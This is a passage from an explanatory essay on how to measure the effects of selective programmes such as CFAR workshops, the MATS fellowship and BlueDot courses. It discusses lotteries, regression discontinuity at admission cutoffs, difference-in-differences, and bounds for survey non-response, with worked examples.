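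The 12-point figure may understate a fellowship's effect on the field, even for a funder of that fellowship alone. If the other fellowships have a fixed number of places, each lottery loser who takes one displaces someone else. Closing the fellowship would send more of its applicants to compete for those places, displacing more people. Counting the people displaced brings the effect on the field back to 20 points per place.

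The same formula applies when people who win a place fail to attend. Animal Advocacy Careers invited 161 people to its course, of whom 120 completed at least a tenth of it and only 42 finished. The organisation rightly included in its comparison every invited person for whom it had valid data. Comparing only the 42 finishers with the control group would have reintroduced selection bias, because people who finish an online course are probably more diligent or more interested than people who abandon it.

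One commenter on the audit suggested assigning applicants at random to one programme or another. Everyone would get some training, and the result would show which programme was better, but not whether either was better than no training.

### Placebo effects and biased answers

People randomly assigned to a workshop or a control group still know which group they are in. Those who attend may feel better because they expect the workshop to help, which is a placebo effect. They may also say they feel better, even if they don't, because they have given up four days for the workshop and like the people who ran it. Those who missed out may be disappointed and give more negative answers. All of these effects would increase the measured difference between the groups.

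Keys thought a control group that received nothing would not have settled the matter for CFAR, partly because his main worry about reporting was that people learned at a workshop which answers sounded good. Nobody in such a control group would have learned this. A drug trial avoids the problem by giving the control group a dummy pill. Trials of psychological and behavioural programmes often use an attention control instead, as Beal, Stuifbergen, Volker and colleagues (2009) note in *Women's experiences as members of attention control and experimental intervention groups*. Its members typically spend a similar amount of time with staff but do not receive the part of the programme being tested.

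Keys thought a placebo was infeasible for an intensive four-day workshop. The closest substitute would be a four-day retreat with similar company and no rationality classes. That comparison would be interesting, but it would subtract the friendships and changes in self-image that he counts among the workshop's effects, so it would show only what the classes add to a retreat rather than the workshop's full effect.

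An easier remedy is to measure something that participants' feelings cannot bias. Animal Advocacy Careers looked up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn between 7.5 and 13 months after they applied. A commenter advised also having someone rate the jobs without knowing which applicants had been invited. Checking jobs would work for a fellowship that aims to get people jobs, but it would be little use for a workshop that aims to make people less stuck.

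### CFAR's 2012 trial

CFAR randomised admission for some applicants to its summer 2012 workshops. Fifteen won a place and 17 became controls. Both groups took surveys before the workshops and again about a year later, and asked friends to fill in a survey about them. CFAR also interviewed people beforehand about intellectual topics, hoping to score how well they formed beliefs. The scoring was unreliable and took a lot of work, so CFAR dropped the interview from the follow-up.

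Everyone else who attended that summer and agreed to take part also took the surveys, as did volunteers from LessWrong, but neither group was randomly assigned. They made the study bigger, but comparisons that include them can contain a selection effect, so they don't add to the 32 people in the randomised trial.

CFAR first described the results in a fundraising post in December 2013. It said that income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen after a year, and called this "non-negligible evidence of absence". That overstated the evidence against effects of a plausible size, because the trial was so small that it could only provide evidence against very large ones. If the workshops had raised happiness by 0.19 SD, the increase Keys measured in 2015, the trial would have had about a one-in-ten chance of finding a significant result.

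When a reader asked CFAR why it had measured outcomes it did not expect to change, it replied that it had asked a small number of people many questions to choose hypotheses for later tests. It added that any result just under the 5% significance threshold would probably be a fluke.

Keys later reported that the trial had found increases in general self-efficacy (seeing problems as solvable and oneself as able to solve them) and in emotional stability, both significant at the stricter 1% level. He warned that a small sample and a long list of outcomes make false positives more likely and exaggerate the effects that do reach significance. The exaggeration must have been considerable. Without adjusting for earlier scores, groups of 15 and 17 must differ by nearly one standard deviation to reach the 1% level. Even with the best possible adjustment, the difference in emotional stability would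 have to be about half a standard deviation, whereas the 2015 study found rises of 0.16 in self-efficacy and 0.13 in emotional stability.

Keys described the 2015 results as something like a conceptual replication of these two, and they make it less likely that both were flukes. But the 2015 study had no control group, so it can't confirm that the workshop caused either change. It also used a different scale for self-efficacy. In 2012 Keys counted "I feel like my life is stuck" as a self-efficacy question, but by 2015 he treated it as a separate measure of well-being.

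In 2013 CFAR said it would run another randomised trial soon if it could fund one, and it later expected to randomise some admissions in 2015. Instead it ran the larger 2015 study. In the discussion of that study, a member of the 2012 control group said they had still never attended a workshop and suggested that CFAR follow up with the group again. A longer follow-up would have been cheap, but it could not have made up for having only 32 people.

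### Why MATS does not randomise

In 2026 a commenter who works in global health proposed that MATS randomise entry among its best applicants for one round. Kidd doubted that the result would be worth much, and his main objection was urgency. His median forecast is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, is only a few years away. He therefore thinks that every cohort counts, and that admitting slightly weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time when it matters most.

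MATS could not easily impose a lottery either. Its mentors are volunteers, and Kidd regards them, rather than the fellows, as its main client. The mentors make the final choice of fellows with help from the staff, and the best mentors want to work only with the strongest applicants. Kidd says that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, so MATS has good reason not to annoy them.

This is a serious objection to drawing lots for every place, but a lottery can leave room for mentors' preferences. A mentor who rates two applicants about equally could let MATS toss a coin between them. If 40 of the roughly 100 mentors in each cohort agreed to do so, three cohorts would produce 120 winners and 120 losers. Applicants whom a mentor clearly preferred would get in as usual. The trial would measure the effect of MATS on people near the margin, but not on the strongest applicants.

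Kidd also objected to the delay. The outcomes he considers most valuable, which are new research organisations, leading roles and field-defining research, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. The commenter who proposed the trial had said that measuring faster career progress might take three to five years of follow-up, which is not unusual in global health. That is a long wait for someone who expects the world to look very different by then. Kidd wondered whether a panel of experts could grade fellows' research at the end of the programme. This would show sooner which fellows did well, but it would not measure the programme's effect, because the control group would have no comparable project to submit.

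The commenter thought a trial could show whether MATS works and help it improve. For example, the trial might reveal that MATS gets more people into jobs but not into better ones, or that fewer people go on to work on making AI more powerful rather than safer.

### Is the answer worth a weaker cohort?

The disagreement turns on the value of information, which is how much better people's decisions would be on average if they had the result. For a trial it is roughly:

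value of the result = chance that it changes a decision × money affected × gain per dollar moved

The main drawback of random assignment is a weaker cohort. Suppose MATS drew 120 fellows at random from its best 240 applicants instead of taking the top half. The top half of a normally distributed group averages 0.8 standard deviations above the group's mean. If application scores correlate at 0.3 with later performance, the lottery would lower the cohort's average performance by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 standard deviations.

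The value lost by using a lottery depends on how unequal fellows' contributions are. Suppose a cohort is worth $5 million and the standard deviation of fellows' contributions is 40% of the average. The lottery then loses about 10% of the cohort's value, or $500,000. If there is a 10% chance that the trial's result moves $20 million to something 25% better, the expected gain is also $500,000, so the trial would just break even.

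Both sides have reason to question those assumptions. If a few fellows account for most of the impact, the standard deviation could be twice the average contribution, and the lottery would cost $2.4 million. If there is an even chance that the result arrives too late to matter, its value halves. Kidd also said that the obvious alternatives to fellowships, such as academic grants, mostly have as much money as they can use, which reduces the gain from moving funds. A trial with 120 people per group has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise in placements from 50% to 60%, so it might well produce nothing that would persuade a funder.

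But several funders could use the same result. If it had a 20% chance of moving $50 million, the sum that Kairos had just raised, to something 25% better, it would be worth $2.5 million, enough to cover even the high estimate of the cost. This assumes that funders would act on it. The reader who questioned CFAR about its 2012 results also asked whether any trial could lead it to shut down or to admit that it was a worse use of donations. CFAR replied that it was changing its curriculum based mostly on intuition and less on formal tests. If so, another null result would probably have changed little.

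Other programmes would lose much less by randomising. An online course without scarce mentors loses little by admitting a random half of its suitable applicants. A young organisation may also gain more from what it learns than it loses. A commenter on CFAR's December 2013 post thought that its training was then more valuable for testing and research than for what it taught. MATS would also lose almost nothing by tossing a coin between applicants whom a mentor cannot rank, because the mentor would judge the cohort to be just as good either way. Kidd's refusal to randomise is reasonable for the places that mentors care about most, given his view of how little time is left. Thomas-Walters replied that such urgency was a reason to study people whom MATS had already accepted or rejected, which would not make any cohort worse.

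## Rejected applicants as a comparison group

A programme that does not select participants at random can still compare them with applicants it rejected. In the summer of 2011 the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, ran a week-long rationality "minicamp" for 25 people. The comparison group was made up of applicants who had passed the first screening but not the last. Both groups filled in a long anonymous survey about income, happiness, anxiety and relationships, which the organisers planned to repeat a year later.

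The organisers called the rejected applicants a control group. A reader objected that if participants improved more over the year, the likelier reason was that the organisers had picked people with more potential. One organiser agreed that the groups differed, because the team had discussed random admission but chosen to take the 25 people it most wanted. She argued that they had selected for accomplishments rather than for potential to grow. Younger applicants had done less and so were less likely to get in, although they probably had more room to improve. If she was right, the comparison would understate the minicamp's effect. But people with impressive records may also be the ones improving fastest, in which case it would overstate the effect.

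The organisers sensibly also noted which rejected applicants had come closest to getting in. If these applicants' lives changed over the year in much the same way as other rejected applicants' lives, but participants' lives improved far more, selection would be a poor explanation for the difference.

They do not appear to have published the comparison. *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, the announcement of the 2012 camps, gave participants' ratings from the last day of the 2011 camp as its evidence. CFAR's 2015 list of its before-and-after surveys began with the summer of 2012.

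### Comparing changes

Surveying both groups before and after is a difference-in-differences design. The evaluator subtracts the comparison group's change from the participants' change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose participants' life satisfaction rises from 6.0 to 6.8 while rejected applicants' rises from 5.5 to 5.9. Comparing the changes removes the initial 0.5-point gap between the groups. Participants gained 0.8 points and rejected applicants gained 0.4, so the estimated effect of the programme is 0.4 points. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme, an assumption known as parallel trends. Selection can violate this assumption. For example, if staff admit the applicants who seem happiest and most energetic at interview, regression to the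 mean will tend to narrow the gap between the groups and hide part of any benefit. Evaluators can look for violations by measuring both groups at least twice before the programme to see whether the gap was already changing.

In 2024 James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh studied EAGx, a series of regional effective altruism conferences, by surveying people who attended and people who didn't. A commenter urged them to get more of the comparison group to answer, and mentioned a response rate of 5%. At that rate, the people who answered may be mainly the unusually keen ones. In an audit, Thomas-Walters called the study the closest precedent in effective altruism, but noted that it didn't use the conferences' admissions process, which could have supplied a comparison group.

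Difference-in-differences suits workshops better than career programmes. Almost no applicants work in AI safety before a fellowship, so the "before" figures are close to zero in both groups. Subtracting them leaves the gap in placement rates almost unchanged, and that gap still includes the selection effect.

### The jump at the cutoff

Regression discontinuity deals with that selection effect by comparing applicants just above and just below the admission threshold. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants from 0 to 100 and admits everyone who scores 70 or more. Someone who scores 69 is probably about as able as someone who scores 70, but only one of them gets a place. If the share of people who enter the field rises smoothly with the score but jumps at 70, the fellowship is the most likely cause.

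The evaluator plots each applicant's outcome against her score. She fits one line to the people just below the cutoff and another to the people just above it. With S for the score and c for the cutoff, the lines are:

below the cutoff: Y = a₀ + b₀ × (S − c)

above the cutoff: Y = a₁ + b₁ × (S − c)

At the cutoff, S − c is zero, so the lower line predicts an outcome of a₀ for a rejected applicant with that score, and the upper line predicts a₁ for an admitted one. The estimated effect is the height of the jump, a₁ − a₀.

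The lines are needed because applicants just below the cutoff are usually slightly weaker than those just above it. Suppose the chance of entering the field rises by one percentage point with each extra point on the application, and the two lines reach the cutoff of 70 at 50% and 62%. Rejected applicants with scores between 60 and 70 average 65, and 45% of them enter the field. Admitted applicants with scores between 70 and 80 average 75, and 67% of them enter. The difference between the two groups is 22 percentage points, of which 12 are the fellowship's effect and 10 come from selection. A narrower band of scores would reduce the selection effect but leave fewer people to study.

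A small programme may have too few applicants to fit lines, but it is still worth comparing the people admitted with the best of those rejected. Selection normally favours the people admitted, so this comparison tends to exaggerate the programme's effect. If they still do no better, the programme probably adds little, unless many of the rejected applicants found something just as good elsewhere.

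Often the cutoff only changes the chance of taking part, because some people turn down their places and staff make exceptions. This is called a fuzzy design, and the evaluator divides one jump by another:

effect = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the share who attend

If attendance rises from 10% just below the cutoff to 90% just above it, and entry into the field rises by 12 percentage points, the effect of attending is 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 percentage points. This estimate applies only to applicants whose attendance depended on which side of the cutoff they fell, just as the estimate from a randomised encouragement design applies only to people whose attendance depended on the encouragement.

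### How the cutoff can mislead

The design fails if somebody can choose which side of the cutoff an applicant falls on. Staff who know that the cutoff is 70 might raise a favourite's score from 69. Evaluators therefore check whether suspiciously many applicants scored just above the cutoff and suspiciously few just below it. They also repeat the analysis on things the programme can't have changed, such as age or earlier publications. A jump in one of those at the cutoff suggests that the two groups already differed. The safest scores to use are those that reviewers gave before anyone knew the cutoff.

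The comparison also depends on how staff choose the cutoff. A commenter who rates applicants for ML4Good said that its cutoff is not arbitrary, because the programme can admit everyone who meets a fixed standard instead of filling a set number of places. The comparison still works if staff set that standard before they see the scores. But if they look at the scores first and put the cutoff at a natural gap, say between the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates, the applicants on either side already differ in quality, and that difference will look like an effect of the programme.

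The comparison also requires that nothing else relevant changes at the admission cutoff. If a fellowship refers its near-misses to another course, the jump in outcomes at the cutoff measures only how much better the fellowship is than that course. Evaluators can also test for jumps at scores where there is no cutoff. Finding several would suggest that the fitted lines match the data badly.

The design can work even if the score is a poor measure of applicants. Another commenter on the audit described a hiring round in which panellists had quite different ideas of what made a strong candidate, but the final scores hid this. He expected the problem to be worse with changing panels of volunteer mentors. Such scoring is bad for admissions but does the design little harm, because the design uses whichever score decided admission. The more that score depended on luck, the more alike the applicants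 near the cutoff are.

There is some evidence that admission depends partly on luck. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reported that 14% of BlueDot's "strong yes" applicants went on to submit a high-quality project, against 12% of other participants, though facilitators singled out 11% of the first group and only 5% of the second. The comparison covers only people BlueDot admitted, so it can't show that rejected applicants were as good. However, Jones looked up a few rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot should probably have admitted them.

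### The price in numbers

Fitting two lines requires a larger sample, because a₀ and a₁ lie at the edge of the data, where a fitted line is least certain. If scores are spread evenly on each side of the cutoff, each of these predictions has four times the variance of a simple average of the same people, so regression discontinuity needs about four times as many people as a lottery for the same precision. The ratio falls to 1 ÷ (1 − 2/π), or about 2.75, if scores follow a bell curve, the cutoff is at the average, and both lines have the same slope.

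A lottery needs 167 people per group to detect a rise in placement from 50% to 65%. If regression discontinuity needs four times as many people, it would take nearly 670 on each side of the cutoff, all reasonably close to it. A fellowship with 120 people on each side would get only as much information as a lottery with 30 per group, and could reliably detect only a rise from 50% to about 82% or more. If the cutoff is fuzzy and attendance jumps by only 50 percentage points there, the required number quadruples again.

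Thomas-Walters accepts that most programmes are too small to do this alone and proposes pooling their data. Each applicant's score would be expressed as its distance from their programme's cutoff. The pooled result would show whether such programmes work on average, but not which ones do.

### Evidence from grants and start-ups

Researchers have used this design on selective programmes for years. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for people who had recently finished a PhD. Every winner had a higher score than every loser, so the cutoff was sharp. They pooled many competitions and compared applicants one or two places above the cutoff with those one or two places below it. Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, against 10% of the narrow losers. By 2018, 28% of the winners and 19% of the losers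 were full professors. Applicants in neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list did not differ in later grant success, which supports the view that the first grant caused the gap in mid-career grants. Publications and citations showed no jump at the cutoff.

Part of the gap arose because only 40% of losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of winners. A quarter of the losers who applied were successful, so if losers had applied as often as winners, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%. By this rough estimate, discouragement explains about a third of the gap. Some people who narrowly miss a fellowship may likewise take rejection as a sign that they don't belong in AI safety. The comparison would then count the harm the fellowship did to them as a benefit to the people it admitted.

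Effects of this size may also be unusual. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a preprint covering 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, found that 26% of applicants who won an early grant later won further funding, compared with 15% of those who were rejected. Among applicants who scored close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from selection, even in a field where funders screen applicants carefully.

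The preprint also re-examined an earlier finding that narrow losers who applied again went on to produce more highly cited work than narrow winners, which could suggest that the setback helped them. The preprint suggests instead that the difference arose because losers mostly reapplied only if their research was going well. An evaluator who compared the quality of research only among people who stayed in AI safety could make the same mistake. If weaker near-misses leave the field and weaker fellows remain, a useful fellowship will appear to make people worse at research.

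A business accelerator is closer to a bootcamp. In *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018) studied Start-Up Chile, which brings about 100 young companies at a time to Santiago for six months and gives each about $40,000 and office space. Judges scored 3,258 applications over seven rounds. The accelerator meant to take the top-ranked companies, but it made exceptions and some winners declined, so ranking above the cutoff raised the chance of taking part by only about 17 percentage points. Participants could then compete for places in a "school" that offered monthly guidance and introductions. Staff generally turned down anyone who scored below 3.6 in the pitching contest, and the chance of a place jumped by 52 percentage points at that score.

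The number of applicants showed no suspicious break at either cutoff. Companies just above 3.6 were more likely to have raised money beforehand, mostly from friends and family, so Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee adjusted for it. The accelerator had not tracked companies that didn't take part, so the researchers gathered results from the web for every applicant. Only 9% of applicants answered a later survey. The school, combined with the cash and office space, increased the average amount raised from about $37,000 to $112,000 and the average number of employees from 0.9 to 1.8. The researchers found no effect of cash and office space alone, but that null result is weak because dividing by a jump of 17 points multiplies the margin of error by six. The positive result is based on 59 schooled companies among 276 competitors and on an informal rule, and Leatherbee sat on the accelerator's advisory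 board at the time.

### Where MATS has a usable cutoff

MATS turns away far more people than most AI safety programmes do. The most detailed account of how it chose its summer 2026 fellows is an unsigned website, generated on 10 May 2026, with 31 analyses of MATS application records. Its author evidently had inside access, and the account agrees with Kidd's remark that mentors make the final choice, but it shouldn't be read as an official statement.

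About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened the applications and then scored those that passed. On the largest track, for experimental research, half of the composite score came from research skills, 35% from technical skills and 15% from soft skills. The top 600 or so could apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. About 120 people received offers, and about 63 more went on a waiting list. The first cutoff looks ideal for regression discontinuity, because staff can't move a favourite above it if a model has already graded everyone by the same rules.

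The records show a messier process. One of the 31 analyses, *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, divides 1,683 applicants on this track into fifths by score.

| Composite score | Reached the mentors | Ranked by at least one mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 1% |
| Second fifth | 30% | 3% |
| Third fifth | 31% | 3% |
| Fourth fifth | 58% | 8% |
| Highest fifth | 99.7% | 29% |

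With a strict cutoff at the 600th place, nobody from the lowest three fifths would have reached the mentors. About 260 of them did, and 791 applicants reached the mentors in this track alone. The site refers to "special advances", so some people got through by another route. A fuzzy regression discontinuity design might still work. The table is consistent with the chance of reaching the mentors jumping from 31% to nearly 100% at some score in the fourth fifth, but it is also consistent with a gradual rise. Only a plot with narrower score bands could show which happened.

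Even a clean jump at the gate would help little, because most people who reach the mentors don't get in. In the fourth fifth of applicants, mentors ranked about one in seven of those who reached them. Passing the gate would raise the chance of being ranked by about 10 points, but the chance of an offer by only about 6, since roughly a third of the people ranked went on the waiting list. If the fellowship raises entry into the field by 20 points, passing the gate would raise it by little more than one point. Even a lottery would need over 20,000 people per group to detect a difference that small.

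There is no second score cutoff once applicants reach the mentors. *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* splits 575 of these applicants into tenths by score. From the lowest tenth to the highest, mentors ranked 19%, 7%, 30%, 2%, 28%, 16%, 26%, 28%, 35% and 38% of applicants. The analysis nevertheless describes a "strong floor" and favours automatically rejecting the bottom 30% to 40% in future. That rule would give evaluators a sharp cutoff, though one still far from the final offer. It would also have excluded about a quarter of the people whom mentors ranked in 2026.

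The mentors' own lists are more promising. Each has a cutoff between the last applicant to get an offer and the first who didn't, and an evaluator could pool these cutoffs as Bol and colleagues pooled grant competitions. But about 100 mentors share 120 places, so most have only one or two, and a mentor's first choice may be much better than the second. Mentors also know how many places they have, so they can guarantee a particular applicant an offer by ranking that person first, which violates the design's assumptions. The comparison would be most convincing if mentors noted, before the offers went out, which decisions had been close, much as the minicamp's organisers did in 2011.

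The sample would still be small. Even if no lines had to be fitted, comparing the 63 people on the waiting list with 63 fellows who narrowly beat them could detect only a large rise in placement, from 60% to at least about 82%. With three similar cohorts, the smallest detectable rise would be about 13 percentage points. Some people on the waiting list may also get in later, which would weaken the comparison further.

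### The few best participants

Commenters on the audit objected that a study of near-misses leaves out the few best participants, who were never near the cutoff. Those people would probably have entered the field without help, as Thomas-Walters replied, but a programme may still improve their work. Suppose one person in a cohort of 60 produces half of its impact and the other 59 share the rest equally. The last ten admitted then contribute about 8.5% of the total. Even if the programme caused all of that 8.5%, making the top participant 17% more productive would add just as much.

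The objection depends on staff being able to tell in advance who the star will be. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". People like that might well be near a cutoff. But the ML4Good rater had never seen anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted end up in the top tenth. The bottom tenth of a group of 15 is only one or two people, so he would have had few chances to see this happen.

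A lottery would not solve the problem either. If one person accounts for half of the impact, the result depends mostly on which group she is assigned to, and a trial of a few hundred people is too small to average out that chance. Studies of this size can show whether a programme gets more people into the field, but not what it does for one exceptional researcher. Thomas-Walters grants that her design is better suited to deciding how many people a programme should admit than whether it should exist.

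The preprint on research grants estimated the effect of early funding on applicants far from the line, using a statistical model that inferred each applicant's underlying quality from review scores and citations. It concluded that early funding helped these applicants win more funding later too. The model's results depend on assumptions about how closely scores and citations track quality, though this finding held when those assumptions changed. AI safety programmes have much less data for such a model.

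### Permission to use the records

Applicants give a programme their details so that it can decide whom to admit. Studying their careers years later is a different purpose, and Thomas-Walters says a programme shouldn't simply reuse the records. It needs either fresh consent or a legitimate-interests assessment, a written justification under data protection law that weighs the programme's reasons against the applicants' privacy. She adds that analysts should work with codes instead of names and should not report on individuals. One member of staff could look up each person's job and remove the names before an outside analyst sees the data.

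Asking for consent after admissions decisions could distort the results. Accepted applicants may agree out of gratitude, while rejected ones may ignore the request, especially if they have since left the field. The narrowly rejected applicants who agreed would then be the more successful ones, making the programme look less useful than it was. Thomas-Walters recommends adding a consent checkbox to future application forms. Applicants would tick it before they knew the decision, so accepted and narrowly rejected applicants should agree at about the same rate.

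## People who drop out or do not answer

People who agree to take part in an evaluation may still quit the programme, complete the first measurement but not the last (attrition), or ignore a survey (non-response). Those who quit the programme can remain in the study. Someone who leaves a course in its second week may be willing to tell the organisers a year later where she works, while a fellow who finished and found a good job may be too busy to reply.

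### Counting the people who quit

Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people and 20 of them quit. A year later, 64 of the 80 who finished and 6 of the 20 who quit are working in AI safety. The placement rate is 80% among finishers but 70% among everyone admitted. The rate is higher among finishers partly because people who are struggling or losing interest are the most likely to leave. Keys mentions an extreme case in which some drug treatment programmes report very high success among people who finish only because almost everyone who relapses drops out.

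Leaving out the quitters also biases a comparison with lottery losers, as it would have in Animal Advocacy Careers' trial of its online course. If the fellowship in this example had no effect, about 70 of 100 losers would enter the field too, and comparing them with the finishers would suggest an effect of 10 percentage points. Some of the losers would have quit too if they had won, but the evaluator can't tell which ones to leave out.

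BlueDot Impact was right to divide by the whole cohort when it evaluated its 2022 course. It reported that 123 people, or 37% of the cohort, went on to work roughly full-time on AI safety. Dividing by the number who finished would have made the course look more successful.

### When the two groups answer differently

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but the people who answer the final survey may differ between the groups. Suppose a fellowship with no effect gives places to 120 applicants by lottery and rejects 120. In each group, 72 people enter the field and 48 don't. All the rejected applicants answer the survey, but half of the 48 fellows who didn't enter the field are embarrassed and ignore it. Of the 96 fellows who answer, 75% are in the field, compared with 60% of the rejected applicants. The fellowship appears to raise entry by 15 percentage points only because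 some fellows didn't answer.

Missing answers can also bias the result by making a fellowship look less useful than it was. A rejected applicant who has since left the field has little reason to open an email from the fellowship that turned her down. If many like her don't reply, the control group will look too successful. In Animal Advocacy Careers' trials, more of the control group than of the invited applicants failed to finish the surveys, so this bias could have hidden part of any effect.

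Equal response rates are reassuring only if the same sorts of people are missing from both groups. Suppose 24 people in each group of 120 don't answer. The missing winners have all left the field, while the missing losers all work in it and are too busy to reply. Then 75% of the winners who answer are in the field, compared with 50% of the losers who answer, even though the fellowship still has no effect. An evaluator can partly check for this by comparing the missing people in each group on details from their applications, such as age and experience, but this won't reveal differences that arose after they applied.

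### The 61 people CFAR lost

In CFAR's 2015 study, 61 of the 196 participants did not complete the second survey. Keys expected people who had benefited more from the workshop to be more willing to fill in a half-hour survey for CFAR. He estimated how much this mattered using each person's overall improvement on twelve measures, which averaged 0.54 standard deviations among the 135 respondents.

Keys then looked at the order in which people had answered, because those who needed several reminders probably resemble the non-respondents more than those who replied at once do. The quickest tenth had improved by 1.29, far more than the rest. Among the others, improvement hardly depended on when they answered, and a line fitted to their results falls only from about 0.46 to 0.42. He extended this line to estimate an improvement of about 0.41 for the people who never answered, which gave an average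 of 0.51 for all 196.

This method assumes that people who ignored every reminder were much like those who answered only after the last one. It also depends on leaving out the quickest tenth when fitting the line. There is some reason to do so, because improvement drops sharply after the first tenth and then levels off. But a single straight line through all the respondents would fall much faster and, by a rough calculation from Keys's figures, would put the average for all 196 at about 0.4. The flatter line is fitted to about 115 people, so its prediction for the non-respondents has a margin of error of about half a standard deviation, and they may not have improved at all.

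If the people who didn't answer had no change on average, the average for everyone was 0.69 × 0.54, or 0.37. Keys thought this too pessimistic, but he pointed out that the true average could be even lower. Some people's lives get worse over a year, and they may be especially unlikely to answer.

| Assumption about the 61 non-respondents | Average improvement for all 196 |
|---|---|
| They improved as much as the respondents | 0.54 |
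| They continue the trend, leaving out the quickest tenth | 0.51 |
| They continue a straight line through all respondents | about 0.4 |
| They did not change | 0.37 |
| They got worse by as much as the respondents improved | 0.20 |
| They got worse by 1.2 standard deviations | 0 |

The last row is very hard to believe, because non-respondents would have had to get worse by more than twice as much as respondents improved. Non-response could plausibly explain a third of the average improvement, but not all of it.

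CFAR also followed up with people who had not responded from its two most recent workshops, held in January and April 2015. This raised the response rate from 77% to 88%, or 42 people out of 48. The average improvement among these 42 was again 0.54, which Keys took as a sign that attrition had little effect on the result.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the extra effort brought in only about five people. If those five hadn't improved at all, the 37 who answered without it would have averaged 0.61, so the extra effort would have lowered the average by 0.07, which is easy to miss. Keys compared these two workshops with the whole sample, but comparing the five latecomers with the other 37 would have been more informative. The average for 42 people also has a margin of error of about 0.3, so it could easily have matched the overall figure by chance. The extra effort did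 clearly leave fewer people whose results had to be guessed. If the six people still missing hadn't changed, the average for these two workshops would be 0.47, compared with 0.37 for the whole study on the same assumption.

### Worst-case bounds

When the outcome is a yes or a no, an evaluator can calculate how far non-response could possibly distort the result. She first counts every missing person as a "no" and then counts every missing person as a "yes":

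lowest possible share = response rate × share among respondents

highest possible share = lowest possible share + (1 − response rate)

In 2024, MATS published a survey of alumni from its first four programmes. It received 72 responses, a rate of 46%, and about 85 people did not answer. Of the respondents, 78% said they were working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% (0.46 × 78%), if none of those who did not answer were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were.

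These bounds require no assumption about the missing alumni, but they are 54 percentage points apart. The gap always equals the share of people who didn't answer, so surveying more alumni at the same response rate would not narrow it. The ordinary margin of error for 72 people is about 10 points either way, so evaluators who report only that margin leave out the larger source of uncertainty.

Neither extreme is likely, so an evaluator can also try an assumption in between. If the missing alumni were half as likely as the respondents to work on alignment, the true share would be 57%. An evaluator can also ask how different the missing people would have to be to overturn a conclusion. For fewer than half of all alumni to be working on alignment, the share among the missing would have to be below about 26%, a third of the share among respondents. It therefore seems likely that a majority work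 on alignment, but the responses don't support a much stronger claim.

A correction to the survey shows why late answers matter. Only one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. MATS later learned of two more alumni from the same programmes who did such work. Both first completed the survey in September 2024, after MATS had closed the dataset. Adding them would give 3 out of 74 (4.1%), but MATS rightly warned that this figure would be misleading without the several other alumni who also answered late. The numbers are tiny, but people who have moved away from a programme's goals may well be slower to report it.

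Paying people to answer could narrow the bounds at little cost. A commenter on the 2026 audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to complete a survey. At that price, getting answers from all 85 MATS alumni who did not respond would cost $4,250. If half of them replied, the response rate would rise to 73% and the gap between the bounds would halve.

### Lee bounds

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful for comparing two groups, because an evaluator has to assume the best about one group's missing people and the worst about the other's. Suppose a lottery has 100 winners and 100 losers. Eighty winners answer the survey, and 56 of them (70%) are in the field. Seventy losers answer, and 35 (50%) are in the field. The observed difference is 20 percentage points, but the worst-case bounds run from −9 to 41 percentage points.

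Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, are often much narrower. They assume that the two groups were alike at the start, so the ten extra winners probably answered only because they had won, while similar people among the losers did not answer. The evaluator doesn't know which ten winners these are, so she compares the groups twice, first leaving out the ten winners with the highest outcomes and then leaving out the ten with the lowest instead.

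First she removes the ten most successful winners. Of the remaining 70, 46 (66%) are in the field, a difference of 16 points. Then she puts those ten back and removes the ten least successful. Now 56 of the remaining 70 (80%) are in the field, a difference of 30 points. The effect therefore lies between 16 and 30 points, apart from sampling error.

The narrower range is valid only if winning a place never makes anyone less likely to answer. The example of the embarrassed winners breaks this rule, and so does the one with 24 people missing from each group. In the second case the response rates are equal, so there is nobody to trim and the method would confirm the false effect. Lee bounds also describe only people who would answer whether they won or lost, and that group may be keener than most applicants. They rely on the lottery too, so they can't correct for missing answers in a survey of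 alumni alone.

### Surveys of the willing

MATS ran another alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that 123 people responded, from the first cohort to the most recent, and analyses the 106 from cohorts with application records. Alumni chose whether to take part, and according to the paper, those who did were mostly engaged and successful. It gives no response rate, so readers cannot calculate worst-case bounds as they can for the survey published in 2024.

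Each cohort had few respondents. All the respondents from one cohort reported working at an AI safety organisation, but there were only four. The table implies that about 95% of all 106 respondents worked at one, but the accompanying text gives a figure of "50–80%+", depending on the cohort. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how many MATS alumni work in AI safety, even ignoring any bias from who chose to answer.

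The analysis suggests treating the survey as an upper bound on MATS's impact, but it also counts blank answers as negative ones. For example, it counts someone who skipped the question about funding as having received none. Self-selection probably makes the results look too good, while this rule makes some of them look worse, and the two errors may differ in size. Keys also counted skipped questions as no change, then substituted the average instead and got extremely similar results. Checking both ways is good practice because it shows whether the choice of rule affects the results.

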